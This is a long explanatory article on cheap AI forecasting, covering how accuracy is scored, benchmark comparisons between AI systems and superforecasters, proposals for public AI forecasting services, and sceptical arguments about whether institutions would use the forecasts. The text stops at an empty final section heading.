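# Cheap AI forecasting at scale and its use in institutional decisions

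## What machine forecasts are and how accurate they have become

A machine forecast is a probability, or a distribution over numbers, that an AI system gives for a future event or quantity, such as a 12% chance that a government falls before June or a range for a carmaker's deliveries next quarter. Statistical models have produced such forecasts for weather and economic data for decades, but each model handles one kind of quantity and needs a long record of past data on it. The newer systems are built on large language models, the general-purpose text models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they accept almost any question that someone can put into words.

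Before AI forecasting, a ministry or company that wanted a good probability for a one-off political or business event had few options. It could hire a team of proven human forecasters, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Or it could use a prediction market on the question, if one existed, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens and the price serves as a probability. An AI system now gives an answer in minutes for a few dollars, so an institution could get thousands of forecasts. People disagree more about whether these would improve its decisions than about how accurate the forecasts are, partly because forecasters agreed long ago on how to measure accuracy.

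### From a question to a score

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") answer questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. One question in its spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the registration form a company files to begin a US stock-market listing, before March 15, 2026. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, which have to cover awkward cases in advance. For example, a company can submit a draft S-1 to the regulator confidentially, so the question writer has to say whether a draft counts. Writing clear criteria is difficult, and FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, estimates that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions for ambiguity or other faults.

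Metaculus publishes the prompt it gives its own simple bots. The model receives the question, some background, the resolution criteria with their fine print, a summary of the news and today's date. The prompt includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The model writes how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out No and one way it could turn out Yes, and ends with its forecast as a percentage. After the deadline, the platform's staff check what happened against the criteria and resolve the question, and the forecast is then scored.

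The commonest score is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. For a forecaster with four questions the arithmetic runs:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened | 0.01 |
| 70% | happened | 0.09 |
| 20% | did not happen | 0.04 |
| 60% | did not happen | 0.36 |

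The average is 0.125. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25. Much of the total comes from the one bad forecast.

The squaring has a purpose. If an event's chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so a forecaster does best by stating exactly what they believe. On an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% expects 0.25, the same as someone who says 50%. The first term, $p(1-p)$, does not depend on the forecast.

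Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. This is useful but not enough, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30 of 100 events happen, someone who knows only that overall rate and says 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who can sort the same events into sixty at 10% (six of which happen) and forty at 60% (twenty-four of which happen) is just as well calibrated and gets a better score of 0.15. Human crowds are fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched the rate at which events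 occurred, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

### What a scaffold adds

In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast less accurately than a human crowd. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster humans or generative AI* (2023) suggested that one likely reason was that the model could not keep up with the news. A scaffold, which is a program built around a language model, addresses this by making the model search for information. It also makes the model split the question into parts, draft several forecasts and combine them.

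Cassi AI has one of the strongest forecasting systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) outlines how it works. The system first breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries. For the OpenAI filing, these might be whether the company had hired banks and how long other firms took to file after hiring them. It then retrieves current material and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several language models each produce a forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

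For several seasons, scaffolding did not obviously improve forecasts much. Metaculus's own one-prompt bots regularly finished in the top ten of its tournaments, and one of them came first in early 2025. In spring 2026 none of them made the top ten and only one made the top twenty. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines repeated runs. Metaculus repeats that description from the bot's maker but doesn't present it as the explanation for the win. That seems right, since nobody has publicly tested how much each component contributes. Alexander estimates that unspecialised models are about six months behind specialised ones. On that estimate, a better underlying model soon erases the advantage a scaffold provides.

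### The human yardstick

These systems have to match superforecasters, a group named by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts contradicted one another, and he began collecting predictions that could be checked against events. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that the specialists did barely better than chance, a result Tetlock published in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In a second project, he looked for people who could forecast better. From 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. After each year they picked roughly the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them to work in teams. Most of them kept their lead in later years, which luck alone would not produce. Tetlock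 and Dan Gardner described them in *Superforecasting* (2015), and Good Judgment, a firm that grew out of the project, sells their forecasts to governments and companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Tetlock, runs the main comparison between superforecasters and machines. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Half of the questions, which FRI calls dataset questions, come from templates applied to public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. AI systems answer new questions in every round, but the 39 superforecasters answered only once, on July 21, 2024.

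### The July 2026 result and the quarrel over it

In July 2026 FRI announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. It tested each system against the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis were true, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a gap real. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no named system had done before. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above them.

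According to Harford's figures, by mid-September the superforecasters scored 68.9 on FRI's accuracy index and the best specialised systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. The index is calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events would score 68.9 if they all happened. The superforecasters' score is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, and the ordinary person's to about 0.138.

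Harford observes that ordinary people and ordinary models both score much closer to guesswork than to perfection. That is true, but 100 is a harsh standard, because even a forecaster who knows the exact probability $p$ of an event has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$. If every question had a real chance of either 10% or 90%, a forecaster who stated those chances exactly would average a Brier score of 0.09, which is an index of only 70. An index of 69 might therefore be close to the best that anyone could do, or far below it, depending on how predictable the outcomes were when the questions opened, which the index doesn't measure.

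Index figures from different months are not comparable either. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. FRI corrects each score for the difficulty of the questions, then adds back the average difficulty of the whole pool before computing the index, so everyone's index fell when the pool became harder. Gaps between forecasters on a single date are still informative, though they also shrink as the pool gets harder.

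Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, objected within days of the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* makes three objections that bear on accuracy. First, the comparison sets AI systems that improve every month against human forecasts from 2024. Second, those human forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise their forecasts. Experiments from Tetlock's project found that teams beat individuals. Third, many of the market questions presented as judgment-heavy are not, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The firm adds that it has not found language models equal to its forecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small.

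FRI concedes much of this. It wrote in July that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, that results may change as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the evidence favours parity over machine superiority. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists, especially when only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. Dominus tested whether the humans' particular mix of easy and hard market questions had skewed the comparison, and found that correcting for it changed almost nothing. Whether any system adds information to the market prices it sees is a separate question that belongs with cost and coverage.

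Superforecasters had expected something like this, but later. In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them also doubted that it would mean much. One said that if enough systems entered, one of them would eventually beat the benchmark by luck. That concern is reasonable when there is a single winner, but weaker when systems from several companies score about the same.

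FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 snapshot. On November 19, Alexander, who had recently spoken with people at FRI, was still basing the case for parity on the July result.

### Humans and bots on the same questions

Metaculus gives people and bots the same questions at the same time, so the complaint about a frozen baseline does not apply to it. Ten of its "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on the platform, answer a subset of the bot tournament's questions, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pro team for each season, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

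| Season | Bot team against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no visible progress on the Pros for a year, then closed most of the gap between mid-2025 and early 2026. The Pros' summer lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In July Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that its Pros led by a large margin, but the results of the two 2026 seasons no longer support that claim. The best individuals remain ahead, though by less than before. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

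The firm's point about teamwork is stronger. On yes-or-no questions, a Metaculus "team" forecast is the median of its members' answers, not the result of ten people discussing the question and correcting one another's mistakes. The bots' scores also come from a selected few. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots from the summer, the score fell to −12.08, so a buyer who picks a machine forecaster carelessly could get much worse forecasts than the headline score would lead them to expect.

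Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and bots, support the same conclusion but are noisier, because each Cup has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot named laertes led with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports those standings and compares such contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and has since changed that view.

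By late 2026, the best machine forecasters are about as accurate as the best people on the kinds of questions asked in tournaments. Most of those questions settle within months and on the public record. Good Judgment noted early in the year that the longer-range questions from the 2024 round were still open. When FRI tried conditional questions (how likely is one event if another happens?) about a year ago, the systems available then did significantly worse.

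## The case for abundant machine forecasts as a public service

Dan Schwarz built a prediction market for Google, served as chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs FutureSearch. Some years ago he predicted that governments would decide better once large, visible markets covered the main political, economic and technological questions. In an interview, *AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he calls that prediction a failure because the markets now exist but he sees no better decisions resulting from them. Supporters of machine forecasting argue that officials could use forecasts but hardly ever had them, with the reasons attached, on the questions that mattered to them, because nobody had found a way to get people to produce them.

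### Why people produced the wrong forecasts

Lawrence Phillips, a co-founder of FutureSearch, made the fullest version of this argument in a 2026 proposal on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. He argues that valuable questions tend to be hard, and that a hard question needs something closer to a research project than the few hours most human forecasters give it. Volunteer platforms can't attract that much work, and markets that pay real money can attract it but can't direct it to valuable questions. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026) reports that monthly trading had grown from millions of dollars to billions, but that sport made up 81% of it on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, two of the largest markets. Some of the remaining trading was no more useful to a ministry, such as a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week.

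Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their forecasts. Platforms reward accuracy with money, medals or rank, while writing out the reasons for a forecast takes time, earns no reward and may help a rival. The public therefore gets a bare number and has to trust the platform's record. That may be enough for an election three weeks away, but Phillips doubts that it can settle an argument over a high-stakes decision. FutureSearch had raised the issue in 2024 in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a review of recent advances in the field and of how well forecasters had justified their numbers. FutureSearch praised one early automated system but found both good and bad arguments in its output.

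On this account, AI removes both limits because its labour is cheap and it will work on any question without a prize. People sometimes pitch Schwarz a market in which AI systems bet against one another. He tells them this is an inefficient way to get a good forecast, because an AI will do the research when asked, without the incentive that betting gives people.

### Phillips's proposal

Since it has no need to motivate anyone, the service Phillips describes looks more like a research institute than a market.

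Independent forecasters duplicate much of the same work. Phillips would have AI agents divide a question among themselves and shift effort towards the most promising lines of research. Suppose the question is whether a US federal court will strike down a state AI safety law by June 2028 on the ground that federal law overrides it. One agent could study which existing federal statutes might have that effect, another the chance that Congress passes a new one, and another the weak points of the laws in California, Colorado and New York. The agents would still debate each other, because a reader has more reason to believe a conclusion that a determined opponent has failed to refute.

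The agents would also store their findings, recheck them and use them again. An estimate of what Congress will do, for example, bears on many other questions about AI companies. Each conclusion would link to the findings that support it, and each finding to its own evidence. Many of these findings would not be forecasts. A tournament can reward only answers that can be scored, but AI agents will also compile datasets, profile influential officials and work on questions whose answers may never become public. Reuse helps only where questions overlap, so Phillips, whose own interest is AI strategy, expects specialised systems for particular fields.

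FutureSearch has since built a version of this store into its commercial product. When a new question overlaps with old ones, the system compares the new forecast with the user's own past forecasts and a pool of published ones, then keeps or adjusts it. Users' forecasts stay private unless they publish them, and the company adds its own forecasts about AI labs to the pool. The system can catch some errors by logic alone. If it gives a bill a 30% chance of passing by June and a 25% chance of passing by December, at least one number is wrong, because a bill that passes by June has also passed by December. FutureSearch reports that reconciling the forecasts costs a few dollars per benchmark run, while the research behind them costs a few thousand. It also found that the size of the corrections an agent needs predicts its accuracy, even before any questions have resolved.

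Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. When a US export control blocked access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026, Schwarz used 33 linked forecasts to work out what might follow. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners did, but everyone regained it at the same time. A shared store of findings could spread a mistake like that to every question that draws on it.

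Phillips would use a good part of the computing budget to make the reasoning easy to check, even where this doesn't improve accuracy. At the extreme, readers could trace every non-obvious claim to its source, see the assumptions, and see where the agents looked for contrary evidence and found none. He sets the standard this high because he wants to persuade people who have staked their reputations, and sometimes their identities, on the opposite view.

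Phillips argues that it is hard to accuse a busy market of pushing an agenda because traders profit from being right, and that a company selling forecasts lacks this protection. He therefore wants grants whose stated purpose is finding the truth, and suggests publishing the system's code. He planned to fund the work separately from FutureSearch's business, but the pool that FutureSearch now runs belongs to that business, so it lacks the independence he had in mind.

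People also have to notice the forecasts. Phillips expects this to require something uncomfortably like a marketing department, run by AI agents. The agents would search the web for disputed claims about the future, add forecasts to the discussions, and arrange their findings so that chatbots can retrieve them. If most people come to consult chatbots when making decisions, public forecasts could reach them even if they have never heard of the service.

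Phillips tested parts of the plan with an automated question writer adapted from the one in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). He concluded that a service with human guidance was feasible but that a fully autonomous one was still some way off. Schwarz says the idea became practical once newer models began to produce better answers on broad research tasks when given more computing time. Until about January 2026, the extra time often made answers longer but no better.

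### Why publish, when private tools exist

Phillips thinks people should build private forecasting tools too, and his company sells one. But a private tool helps no one until it has customers, and many good products fail to win them. It also helps only people who ask for a forecast, and the head of a company committed to a risky plan has little reason to ask for one that might give it a 10% chance of success. If that forecast is already public, the company's investors, staff and critics can raise it anyway.

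Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Design sketches* (2026) that when many people can get similar analyses, it becomes much harder for anyone to manipulate the story or exploit what others don't know. This benefit depends on how many people have access, so a better forecast sold to one buyer would not produce it.

### Forethought's three tools

Forethought's sketches are broader and less specific than Phillips's plan. Their aim is what the group calls strategic awareness, meaning an accurate view of one's situation and the dangers and opportunities ahead.

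The simplest tool is a forecast on demand, as easy to get as a search result. In Forethought's mock-up, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. That question is too vague to score, so the system turns it into several precise ones, perhaps with the user's help. It forecasts each one much as existing scaffolds do, but can also use private data the user supplies. It then explains the results and flags where the precise questions may miss the point of the original. It could also flag subjects on which its record is weak. Forethought thinks even a mediocre version could help, because most people now rely on intuition and pundits.

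Scenario planning is instead for people who want to know what might happen and what would push events one way or another. Organisations usually do it in workshops, which are slow and expensive. In the automated version, the user describes a situation and a possible intervention (the example in the mock-up is California seceding). The system identifies the main actors and forces, and language models play the actors, as in a role-playing game. Another model, the "game master", determines what their moves achieve. The system runs the story hundreds of times, analyses the runs for patterns, and reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change would have altered the result.

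Those frequencies have no track record as probabilities. Forethought points out that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that a bias in the game master would affect everything that follows. It suggests testing the method on historical cases, using models that have seen no later data. A foresight specialist who commented on the group's summary, *AI tools for strategic awareness*, argued that much of the benefit of a scenario exercise comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think, and that this benefit is lost when they receive four finished options from a machine.

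The last tool deals with the present by automating open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available material, such as financial disclosures, organisation charts and past statements, to work out what someone is doing and why. Journalists and intelligence analysts do this well but slowly. Forethought imagines a reader clicking on a reported statement, such as a company's explanation of a security breach, and getting a page on who gains from the statement and which other explanations fit the evidence. The system would draw on a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations, and update it with each news story. People with inside information would keep an advantage, and they might start to choose what they reveal with the tool in mind. Forethought guesses, without much confidence, that the analysis of public information could still improve enough to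 make the tool worthwhile.

Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, since the tools may take time to learn and need a lot of computing power. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through forecasts in search results or news articles based on the analysis. Even an organisation that stands to gain won't adopt a tool unless someone inside it is willing to risk their reputation on it.

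### Forecasts in place of AI opinions

Alexander proposes another way for machine forecasts to reach the public. AI companies try to keep their chatbots neutral on controversial questions. He mostly approves, because nobody wants a chatbot that pushes a religion or a political party. But people are handing over more and more of their thinking to these systems, which may not form a view on the questions where better thinking might help most. If chatbots are to have views, someone has to decide which ones, and he doesn't want that to be the company, the government or whichever group complains loudest.

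His solution is to choose a method of reasoning by its score on forecasting questions, have the chatbot report what that method predicts, and leave the value judgments to the user. If a voter asked whom to support, the chatbot would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and help the voter work out which they prefer, without naming a candidate itself. A forecast of a recession under one and a boom under the other might settle the choice. Someone who asks whether to marry their partner might hear that the couple has an 85% chance of divorcing within five years.

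The division is less clean in practice, since someone still has to choose which consequences the chatbot mentions, and a voter who hears about growth and inflation but nothing about prisons has been steered somewhat. The method also has to work on questions unlike those it was tested on. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a treaty his own movement is working for, in which the US and China would agree to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

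### Earlier versions of the idea

Much of this case had already been made by 2024, when AI forecasts were far less accurate. Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, argued that cheap AI labour would allow very thorough investigations of difficult topics, and pointed to existing institutions as examples to follow. These included GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its research in enough detail for others to check, and the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress non-partisan estimates so that Congress depends less on the president's staff. Finnveden wanted such bodies to start before anyone knew which side of each controversy the AI would favour, when rivals might still agree to give its findings some weight. Once the findings are out, the losing side has a motive to call the method unreliable.

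Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, expected forecasts to spread through ordinary software, where they would estimate project budgets or handle unusual insurance claims. Gooen also noted that AI forecasters, once trained, would not need competition or formal resolution rules as incentives. Gooen suggested saving expensive forecasts for reuse, as Phillips later did.

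In *A Predictive Revolution?* (2024), Josh Morrison went further than either of them in tying forecasts to action. He borrowed a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts, acts, senses the result and corrects itself. He argued that governments mostly lack such a loop, except in central banks' interest-rate policy. He proposed a fund for goals that save the state money when achieved, such as more kidney transplants or fewer repeat offenders. The fund would pay for whichever programmes a model predicts will work, officials would measure the results and update the model, and the savings would refill the fund. He also suggested that the US drug regulator approve medicines when their predicted safety and efficacy pass a threshold, then check the predictions against real-world evidence. Morrison thought automation would make these decisions less political, but he warned that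 reliable predictions of how people respond to pressure could help governments coerce them.

Finnveden's second essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which Forethought published, considered why human forecasting had never caught on. Finnveden guessed that forecasting skills are useful but not enough for an outsider to beat an experienced professional, and that professions change their habits slowly. AI developers already measure their systems with numbers, so scoring forecasts requires no change of culture. Once AI has other large advantages over human experts, institutions will have strong reasons to switch to it.

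### The premises

The case rests on the assumption that institutions neglected forecasts because there were too few good ones on the right questions. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* (2026), an essay by a professional foresight adviser, disputes this and argues that the problem is how decision makers determine what is relevant to them.

It also assumes that skill on tournament questions carries over to harder questions and ones that take longer to resolve. Phillips acknowledges that few benchmark questions resemble the ones he cares about. One of the best forecasters Schwarz has worked with expects to lose to the machines on familiar near-term questions but to keep a large edge in a world that AI has transformed.

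Phillips relies on AI systems to follow instructions without an agenda of their own. Finnveden thinks this will sometimes require significant progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Readers also have to trust the results about as much as the results deserve, and Forethought worries about too much trust as well as too little. It expects the tools to do more good than harm, provided that many people get them, but calls this a judgement worth revisiting because the tools could strengthen bad actors as much as everyone else.

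## The case that more forecasts will change little, or do harm

Some excellent forecasters doubt that cheap forecasts will improve decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) is by someone who ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and who now calls forecasting a solution in search of a problem. Such sceptics can accept every accuracy result so far and still think that institutions don't want forecasts, or that people gain more from making a forecast than from receiving one. Others worry about how predictions affect the people they are about, or expect chance to keep AI forecasts from becoming much more accurate.

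### Whether institutions want forecasts

Companies can run prediction markets among their staff, but few have kept doing so. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, reviewed these markets in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) and was much more confident that they fail to catch on than about any explanation of why. The likely reasons it gives include poor software, the difficulty of writing informative questions, and the social disruption the markets cause.

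According to Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, the economist Robin Hanson, who spent much of his career trying to get institutions to adopt prediction markets, blames signalling and prestige. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, helps explain why prestige would be at stake. An adviser who warns that a policy "might" end badly could mean a 10% or a 90% chance. If nothing bad happens, the adviser can reply that it nearly did, or that it still will. An adviser who gives a probability with a date, and is scored on it, can't use those defences.

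Cheap forecasts appeal much more to outsiders than to a director who has promised a minister that a project will finish on time. A forecast that gives the project a 20% chance of meeting its deadline puts the budget in doubt now, and if the project is late, there is a record that the director knew it probably would be. The director has these reasons not to want the forecast however cheap it is.

Alexander, who is mostly enthusiastic about machine forecasts, sees a similar problem in politics. In his July essay for Astral Codex Ten, he says governments persist with policies that no expert who has considered them honestly supports. It isn't obvious why adding an AI to the experts who already oppose these policies would make a difference. He also sees technically minded people post false claims that a chatbot, sometimes one they are helping to build, would quickly correct.

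Michael Story, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, thinks forecasters rely too much on office politics as an explanation because it suits them. Story worked on Tetlock's tournament project and later at the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts for decision makers. Leaders often come to him keen to set up an internal tournament, and he nearly always advises against it. Players want clear-cut questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, but the leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea. Running the tournament costs at least six figures, most employees don't enjoy forecasting, and much of what the organisation learns is which employees are good at it.

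AI systems remove several of these difficulties because they don't need to be kept entertained. They help less with another of Story's complaints, that somebody must suspect a problem before they can write a question about it. Dan Gardner, Tetlock's co-author on *Superforecasting*, gives an example in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*. On September 1, 2001, anyone who asked about the chance of a major terrorist attack in the United States within six months would have been given a very low probability. Gardner argues that the number would hardly have mattered, but that asking the question at all would have shown a better grasp of the situation than most people had.

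The Swift Centre's executive director, a former adviser at the British Treasury, reports the same difficulty in government. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026), he writes that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. He adds that forecasts rarely change the decisions of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long championed forecasting. If he is right, believing in forecasting isn't enough to make people use it. But this is one person's impression, and he competes with other forecasting projects for funding.

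A reader of Gardner's essay asked what anyone would do differently on learning that the chance of a US civil war was 3.14% and not 2.78%. Usually they would do nothing differently. If a precaution costs \$1 million and would prevent a \$20 million loss, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 5%, so both forecasts lead to the same choice. A forecast has value only if it could move the user's estimate across such a threshold. However, the reader was comparing two careful forecasts. An organisation that planned to buy the precaution on a hunch of 20% would cancel it after seeing either of them.

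Supporters reply that institutions rejected forecasting because what they were offered was not very useful. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes cases in which decision makers seemed interested but never received useful forecasts. De Neufville thinks a lone probability was never much help, because decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. An AI system can explain both by answering follow-up questions. Alexander adds that people who find a human's "11%" absurdly precise may accept it from a machine. He hopes that a run of accurate forecasts could build trust over many years, but calls himself pessimistic about the near term.

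An organisation could test these explanations by choosing teams at random and giving them forecasts, with reasons, about decisions they already face. Each team would write down its intended choice before seeing the forecasts. If teams act on welcome forecasts and ignore unwelcome ones, Hanson's explanation looks right and cheaper forecasts won't help much. If they ignore both kinds, the forecasts probably answer the wrong questions, as Story would expect. If teams often change their plans after unwelcome forecasts, that would be evidence for the supporters' view.

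### What people learn by forecasting

Harford thinks people who relied on machine forecasts would miss the thinking that goes into making their own, even if the forecasts were accurate and nobody misused them. In the same way, someone who gets a language model to write an essay may receive an excellent one but misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting it. Like the foresight specialist who commented on Forethought's tools, Harford values scenario exercises because they make people think together.

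His evidence is an experiment by Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) reports that the researchers recruited people for a forecasting tournament lasting many months and randomly assigned some to take part and others to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce, in his first 100 days, that the US would leave the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters had moderated their views on a range of policies and become less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists.

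The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), attributes the hoped-for effect to making opposed camps turn their slogans into probabilities and track their accuracy. Harford connects this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", a term psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined in 2002. For example, people think they know how a flush toilet works until asked to explain it. Later studies found that asking people to explain how a policy such as the US Affordable Care Act works made them humbler and more moderate.

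Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the observation that good forecasters tend to be open-minded. But Good Judgment's summary compares non-forecasters with participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If the analysis left out people who lost interest, some of the difference may come from who stayed. The experiment also measured political attitudes, and a minister with more moderate attitudes doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Harford himself says centrism is not always a virtue.

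More importantly for machine forecasting, the experiment compared making forecasts with not making them. No group read someone else's forecasts, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit people would lose by reading forecasts instead of making them.

The best reply is that a tournament takes months, so hardly anyone would have held one for most decisions, and a machine forecast usually replaces a guess rather than a careful discussion. Readers can also learn from the reasons given with a forecast. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether a new project would halve the rate of respiratory infections in the US by 2040, it gave a 7% chance. One reason was that the country has no routine count of colds across the population, so even a real fall would be hard to demonstrate. A donor to the project could help fix that problem. A team that also wants the benefit of thinking the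 question through can write down its own forecast before looking at the machine's.

The strength of this reply depends on which part of a forecasting tournament changes people. The John Templeton Foundation has funded a project to separate the effects of accountability, feedback on performance and contact with opponents' views. A University of Pennsylvania experiment, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, randomly assigned people to see either similar or diverse forecasts and reasons, and measured their accuracy and their hostility to the other side. If people change mainly because they see opposing reasons, machine forecasts could have the same effect, since a machine can supply as many of those reasons as anyone will read, but they could not replace the experience of committing to a number and turning out to be wrong. A direct test would add a group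 that reads machine forecasts but makes none of its own.

### Predictions as a form of power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worries more about people who believe forecasts than about people who ignore them. *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her 2026 book *Prophecy*, starts from the claim that there are no facts about the future because it doesn't exist yet. She argues that a prediction is at best an educated guess, and often an attempt to get something. She tells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI planned to kill. Asked when he would die, the astrologer said three days before the king, and the king let him live.

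Her argument depends on forecasts about society changing what people expect and therefore what they do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. In Warburton's interview with her, *The best books on Prophecy*, she calls predictions "veiled commands". Someone who announces that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is, in effect, telling students not to study computer science. She also thinks that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what those people do, just as it is easy to predict where a person will be tomorrow if you have put them in jail. The book also ties prediction to surveillance, in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes, and treats both as threats to citizens' control over their own lives. Harford shares some of this unease because the forecasting systems depend on some of the world's most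 powerful companies.

This argument can't be right as a general account of accuracy, because Metaculus's best bots nearly caught up with its professional forecasters on events the bots had no realistic means of influencing. The argument is much stronger where the user of a prediction has power over the person it concerns. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because a model predicts they will quit will never find out which of them would have stayed.

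Supporters can answer that scoring is a good defence against self-interested predictions. An executive who says that everyone will soon use a certain technology, without giving a date or probability, can't be proved wrong. A system with thousands of dated forecasts has a record that outsiders can check. A forecast's influence can also be useful. Véliz accepts that a prediction can be a warning, and a good warning can prevent the event it describes. She advises people to treat predictions as invitations to defy them, which is easier when a forecast gives a 70% chance than when someone presents the event as inevitable.

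But making forecasts accurate doesn't determine who chooses the questions or who sees the answers. An honest, well-calibrated forecast of which towns will hold protests is useful to a government that wants to stop them, which is close to Morrison's worry about coercion. Researchers could measure the "veiled command" effect by publishing forecasts for a random half of a set of similar questions, sealing the rest, and checking whether outcomes move towards the published numbers. To learn whether forecasting is mainly used to control people, they would have to find out who buys the forecasts and what those buyers do to the people concerned.

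### How much room chance leaves

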